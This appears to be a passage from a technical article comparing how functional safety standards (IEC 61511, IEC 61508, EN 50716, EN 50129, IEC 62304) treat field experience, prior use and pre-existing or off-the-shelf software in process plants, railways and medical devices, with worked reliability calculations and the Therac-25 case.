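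The 2016 edition dropped this discount and lowered the general requirement instead. At SIL 2, a function that rarely has to act needs no fault tolerance, and SIL 3 requires tolerance of one fault. *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means* (Derbyshire, 2016), written by a safety engineer, welcomes the new figures because they match a route in IEC 61508 that relies on reliability data from users. A plant can now have the lower redundancy without a prior use claim, but the rules on data are stricter. The 70% confidence level, which was only in a note in 2003, is now a requirement. Failure rates must also come from field feedback on similar devices in a similar operating environment.

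The second edition also introduced the rule on revision numbers and management of change. Derbyshire writes that the rule makes the data auditable and closes a gap in the argument for prior use.

IEC's *Functional safety* (2020), a technical report on the revision, explains that designers often used data that were too optimistic and did not apply to the operating environment. Even good data can become misleading as maintenance and operating practices change, so the revised standard calls for plants to keep collecting performance data and correct any shortfall in performance.

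### Whether a plant can keep good enough records

The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2021) describes prior use as attractive to users who already have the components, want to replace old equipment or cannot find assessed devices for a new plant. But it also warns that the requirements are "very demanding". At a minimum, the user needs:

- a formal system for collecting reliability data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones
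- a way to assess from the data how reliable the device is and whether it suits the intended use
- evidence that the application is clearly comparable
- records of the hours in use
- evidence of the manufacturer's management, quality and configuration systems
- records of firmware revisions, firmware being the device's built-in software
- proof that someone regularly updates and reviews the reliability data.

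A user can delegate the assessment to a supplier or system integrator but keeps overall responsibility.

The best argument for all this work is that operators know their own plant's conditions. BIC Magazine's *Approved equipment selection creates reliability* (2017) argues that suppliers sell a lot of certified equipment with a claimed SIL at least one level higher than the installation can achieve. A certificate covers only the device, and a blocked pipe or poor air supply can stop even a well-designed device from working.

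Few plants have many identical units, though. With six transmitters instead of 60, the same five years would give a PFD of 0.05, which is only SIL 1. Operators can pool their experience, and NAMUR's web-based tool for reporting malfunctions in safety instrumented systems can also support a prior use claim. But pooling weakens the main argument for prior use, because the added hours come from conditions that the operator knows less well.

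Missing records can also change the result. Including two unrecorded dangerous failures among the 60 transmitters would raise the PFD at 95% confidence from 0.005 to just over 0.01, outside the SIL 2 band. Regular testing gives plants an advantage over carmakers, who learn of faults largely through warranty repairs. But if a technician clears a blocked line before the test and records a pass, the failure goes unrecorded.

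Firmware changes are harder to deal with. If half of the 60 transmitters had a different firmware version, each group would have only 1.3 million hours, and each version's PFD would be right at the SIL 2 limit. A revision number helps only if the manufacturer changes it whenever the firmware changes, and the user cannot inspect the code to check. Prior use is therefore more convincing evidence for a mechanical valve, whose problems a maintenance crew can see, than for a smart transmitter.

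## EN 50128 and IEC 62304: railway and medical software without an hours threshold

A railway supplier that buys an operating system, or a medical-device company that uses someone else's code library, knows little about how that software was developed. EN 50128 and IEC 62304 both allow such software, even where a failure could kill someone, and neither requires a set number of operating hours. The developer mainly has to work out what would happen if the software failed.

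### Pre-existing software on the railway

EN 50128 was the European standard for software in railway control and protection systems. CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical engineering, replaced it and EN 50657, which covered software on board trains, with *EN 50716:2023* (2023). CENELEC's members had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting national standards, so EN 50716 is the standard in force as of December 2026. EVS's *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), a draft amendment on AI, would add guidance without changing the fundamental technical requirements.

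EN 50716 has five software integrity levels: Basic Integrity (the lowest) and SIL 1 to 4. SIL 1 requires the same techniques as SIL 2, and SIL 3 the same as SIL 4, so the biggest increase in requirements is between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

Pre-existing software is software developed before the application in question. According to a note, this includes commercial off-the-shelf software, open-source software, and earlier software that does not follow EN 50716 or any version of EN 50128 or EN 50657. Signalling software written to an old edition of EN 50128 therefore doesn't count as pre-existing merely because it is old.

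Clause 7.3.4.7 requires the developer, at every level, to document the requirements that the pre-existing software must fulfil, the assumptions about its environment, and its interfaces with the rest of the software. The clause also requires a precise and complete description of the pre-existing software, although this can be limited to the functions the project uses. The developer must include the pre-existing software when validating the software as a whole.

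At SIL 3 and SIL 4, the developer must also analyse how the pre-existing software could fail and how each failure would affect the rest of the system, then define a strategy for detecting failures and protecting the system from them. Verification and validation must confirm that the protection works, that the pre-existing software meets its requirements and that the assumptions about its environment hold.

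Suppose the software calculates a train's maximum permitted speed. It could return a value that is too low, too high or out of date, or no value at all. A value that is too low only delays the train. To guard against the other failures, the developer might add a separate monitor that compares each value with the fixed limit for that stretch of line, checks how old it is and applies the brakes if something is wrong. The tests would then have to include deliberately wrong values.

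The clause covers service history only at the end, in one sentence that allows statistical evidence in the validation strategy. It gives no number of hours, confidence level or rules for collecting the data. In EN 50716, a service record is only optional support for a validation that the developer has to do anyway, unlike under IEC 61508's proven-in-use route.

The clause is surprisingly lenient at SIL 1 and SIL 2. It requires neither a service record nor a failure analysis, so software released last month needs the same documents and validation as software with ten years of use. An assessor who wanted more evidence could cite a clause on external suppliers, under which previously developed software must comply with the required integrity level.

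The 2011 edition of EN 50128 probably had much the same rule, because CENELEC's list of significant technical changes since then does not include the treatment of pre-existing software. The clearest difference is in the definition, which now also refers to EN 50657.

EN 50716 gives past use a more definite role for development tools. A compiler can introduce a fault into a correct program, so at SIL 1 to 4 the developer needs evidence that its output is correct or that someone would detect an error. This evidence can be a documented history of successful use that lists the projects, known anomalies and successive versions. A new version can rely on its predecessor's evidence if the developer shows that it is unlikely to contain significant new faults. This is more lenient than restarting the count after every change, but the developer also tests the compiled program.

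### From a million hours to 100,000

EN 50129, the standard for complete electronic signalling systems, including their hardware, does contain a number of hours. For SIL 3 and SIL 4, its 2003 edition recommended one million operating hours and at least two years' experience with different equipment. Schäbe and Braband quote this recommendation and note that it came without further explanation.

The next revision, in 2018, replaced the million hours with a recommendation of at least 100,000 operating hours and one year of service, with an unchanged specification and at least ten systems in different applications. These figures are the same for every SIL and come from a note in Annex E of NEN's *EN 50129:2018* (2018), the Dutch standards institute's copy of the text. CENELEC's *EN 50129:2018* (2018) changed the annex as a whole from guidance to a requirement. However, the annex only recommends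 field experience, which is optional under the note and meant for cases where some earlier evidence is missing.

Statistically, 100,000 hours is very little evidence. Ten systems running continuously would reach it in 14 months. By the formula in IEC 61508's Annex D, 100,000 hours without a dangerous failure gives 95% confidence that the dangerous failure rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is too high for SIL 1. The old figure of one million hours supports a limit of 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is within the SIL 1 band, yet the 2003 edition recommended it for SIL 3 and SIL 4. The two railway figures make more sense as a minimum amount of experience to consider alongside other evidence, since neither can have been meant as proof of a failure rate.

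The same note warns that those hours may not cover every function. A self-test routine exists to detect hardware breakdowns. If no hardware broke down during the recorded period, the routine had nothing to detect, and the hours are no evidence that it works. The same applies to the rarely used functions of an operating system or a complex chip.

CENELEC published *EN 50129:2026* in May 2026. National bodies have until 31 May 2029 to withdraw conflicting standards, so the 2018 edition will remain in use for a while. The new edition probably keeps the 100,000-hour figure, since its foreword mentions only one change to Annex E, a new column for Basic Integrity, and the table with the note has the same number and title as before.

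Clause 6.2, on pre-existing items, also keeps its structure. CENELEC's *prEN 50129:2024* (2024), the draft of the new edition, listed the reuse of existing systems among the topics with new requirements or guidance, but the foreword of the final edition does not.

In the 2018 text, clause 6.2 covers complex items whose makers did not follow EN 50129. For a complete system developed under another safety standard, the developer traces the existing evidence and closes any gaps, and an independent assessor checks the result. If the equipment performs only part of a safety function, the developer has to identify each hazardous way it could fail, as seen from outside. There are then three options for each failure:

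- show that it cannot credibly happen
- provide a complete safety demonstration for the equipment at the required SIL
- add something outside the equipment that counters the failure and forces a safe state in time.

### The example controller on a train

The example controller has thin development records, so it could not qualify as a complete system from another safety standard and would have to qualify as equipment that performs part of a function. Its 400 million hours are 4,000 times the figure in Annex E, but if all 20,000 units do the same job, it does not meet the condition of ten systems in different applications.

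Clause 6.2 also requires a failure rate for the equipment, which the service record could supply. But if nobody can tell which parts of the controller cause the hazardous failures, the developer has to use the controller's full failure rate, including harmless failures. Two hundred harmless failures in 400 million hours would then give a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is in the SIL 2 band, even though the controller has never failed dangerously.

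For the controller's software, the required safety integrity level matters more than the operating record. At SIL 2, EN 50716 requires the documents and the validation, and the developer can use the 400 million hours to support the validation. At SIL 3, the developer also needs the failure analysis and the protection, however long the record is.

### SOUP and the medical safety classes

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, was first published in 2006. IEC (2015) amended it with rules for older products. IEC was already working on a second edition at the time, so a manufacturer starting a project now should check whether that edition has replaced the amended text.

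IEC 62304 classes a software item as SOUP (software of unknown provenance) if it is generally available and its makers did not develop it for use in the medical device, or if adequate records of its development are missing. The 2015 amendment added that a medical device's complete software system cannot be SOUP, which prevents a manufacturer with poor records from claiming the lighter SOUP rules for its whole product.

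IEC 62304 has three safety classes instead of SILs. Software is class A if it cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or if the risk is acceptable given any protective measures outside the software. If the risk is still unacceptable with those measures, the software is class B if the possible harm is a non-serious injury and class C if it is death or serious injury.

To choose the class, the manufacturer must assume a 100% probability that the software will fail. An annex to the standard explains that there is no consensus on how to estimate the probability of software failure with traditional statistics. Annex D of IEC 61508, another IEC standard, contains a method for doing so.

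A good record therefore cannot lower the class. If the software in an infusion pump could deliver a fatal overdose, it remains class C even after 400 million hours without a failure. A mechanical limiter that keeps the dose safe whatever the software does could lower the software's class to A.

The class determines what the manufacturer has to do about each SOUP item:

| Clause | Duty | Classes |
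|---|---|---|
| 5.3.3 | Specify what the item must do and how well it must perform | B, C |
| 5.3.4 | Specify the hardware and software it needs to run properly | B, C |
| 7.1.2 | Consider its failure or unexpected results as a possible cause of a hazardous situation | B, C |
| 7.1.3 | If its failure is a possible cause, check the supplier's published defect list for the version in use | B, C |
| 8.1.2 | Record its title, manufacturer and exact version | A, B, C |

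Only clause 7.1.3 draws on other people's experience with the software. A known defect may force the manufacturer to add protection, but years without a defect don't count in the software's favor. The check also depends on what the supplier publishes. A careful supplier with many users will publish a long list of known defects, but if a supplier publishes nothing, the manufacturer has nothing to check.

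If a manufacturer put the example controller's software into the infusion pump, without the mechanical limiter, all five duties would apply in full, regardless of the 400 million hours. The manufacturer would specify what the pump needs from the software and which processor and memory the software requires, then trace what would happen if the software commanded too much of the drug or stopped responding.

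### Legacy software

Clause 4.4 of IEC 62304 treats field experience differently. It covers legacy software, meaning device software that a manufacturer legally put on the market and still sells, but that lacks enough evidence that it was developed in compliance with the current version of the standard. IEC added the clause in 2015 to help manufacturers who had to show compliance with the standard under European directives.

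The manufacturer first assesses feedback on the software, including incidents and near-incidents, from its own staff and from users. It then analyses the risks of continued use and checks that existing protective measures are still valid. Next it compares its documents with those that the standard requires for the software's class. It decides whether to create each missing document by evaluating how much doing so now would reduce the risk. Records of testing the complete software system are compulsory. Finally, the manufacturer identifies the version and records why its continued use is justified.

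Clause 4.4 is the closest equivalent in IEC 62304 to a proven-in-use rule. A company with thousands of devices in hospitals and hardly any incidents could reasonably argue that reconstructing a ten-year-old design document would make nobody safer. If that argument were accepted, past use would replace some of the missing development evidence, as it does under IEC 61508's proven-in-use route.

Clause 4.4 still differs greatly from IEC 61508's treatment of past use. It sets no minimum hours, failure rate or confidence level, and a good record does not change the software's safety class. The clause justifies the continued use of software in a product already on sale, so it is a poor basis for moving that software into a new device. If the example controller's past use was outside medicine, its software was never medical device software, and clause 4.4 does not apply to it.

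The definition of legacy software also depends on the current version of the standard, so a new edition can turn compliant software into legacy software. The railway rule avoids this by accepting compliance with any earlier version.

### Failure analysis or field data

In its introduction to EN 50716, CENELEC accepts that no known method can prove reasonably complex safety software free of faults. This is a good reason to focus on containing failures. A monitor that applies the brakes can work even if the dangerous input never occurred in earlier use.

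Schäbe and Braband estimate that Therac-25 radiation machines had given about 50,000 treatments by 2 June 1985, the day before the first overdose. They count each treatment as an operating hour, but with the 20 patients a day they assume, an eight-hour working day gives only about 20,000 hours. Both figures are far too low for SIL 1 under IEC 61508. However, they are half and a fifth of the 100,000 hours in EN 50129, so a somewhat larger fleet could have reached that figure before anyone was hurt.

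One of the machine's faults involved a variable that controlled whether the software carried out its safety checks. The program increased this variable by one each time instead of setting it to a fixed value. Occasionally it overflowed to zero and the software skipped the checks, so protection inside the same program did not help. The Therac-20, an earlier model, shared some of the software, but its independent hardware interlocks prevented overdoses. The Therac-25's designers left out those interlocks and relied on software, a decision of the kind that the 100% assumption in IEC 62304 should discourage.

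Containment has weaknesses too. It protects only against failures that somebody anticipated, while use across a large fleet can reveal others. It also needs a safe state to fall back on. A train can stop, but a ventilator that stops may kill the patient. The monitor is also a new component, so it has no service record, and it must meet the full safety level.

EN 50129 itself offers some support for field data. NEN's text accepts that railways often have no practical alternative to off-the-shelf products, partly because the railway market is so small that specially developed products can be ineffective against systematic faults. Presumably thousands of users will find faults that a few railways would miss. If so, it seems inconsistent to treat those users' experience as optional.

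Developers can also combine the two kinds of evidence. The example controller's record gives 95% confidence that its dangerous failure rate is below 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. If an independent monitor catches 90% of those failures, the remaining rate is below 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which meets even the strict end of SIL 4. The record alone is far too short to support that claim, and without the record, the developer would have to guess how often the monitor must act. The calculation depends on the 90% figure, which comes from the failure analysis and could be wrong if the analysis missed something.

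EN 50716 allows this argument but gives no method for it, so two assessors could give the same record very different weight. Schäbe and Braband would like standards committees to set minimum requirements that keep engineers' work as easy as possible, and assessors to make sure that projects meet them. For railway software, a short list of conditions for statistical evidence would probably be enough.

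IEC 62304 is harder to defend. Assuming that failure is certain makes sense when choosing a class, because it stops a manufacturer from leaving out protection on the strength of a few years without failures. Once the class is fixed, however, the manufacturer has the same duties for a SOUP item with 400 million failure-free hours as for one released last month, and the older item probably has a longer defect list to work through.
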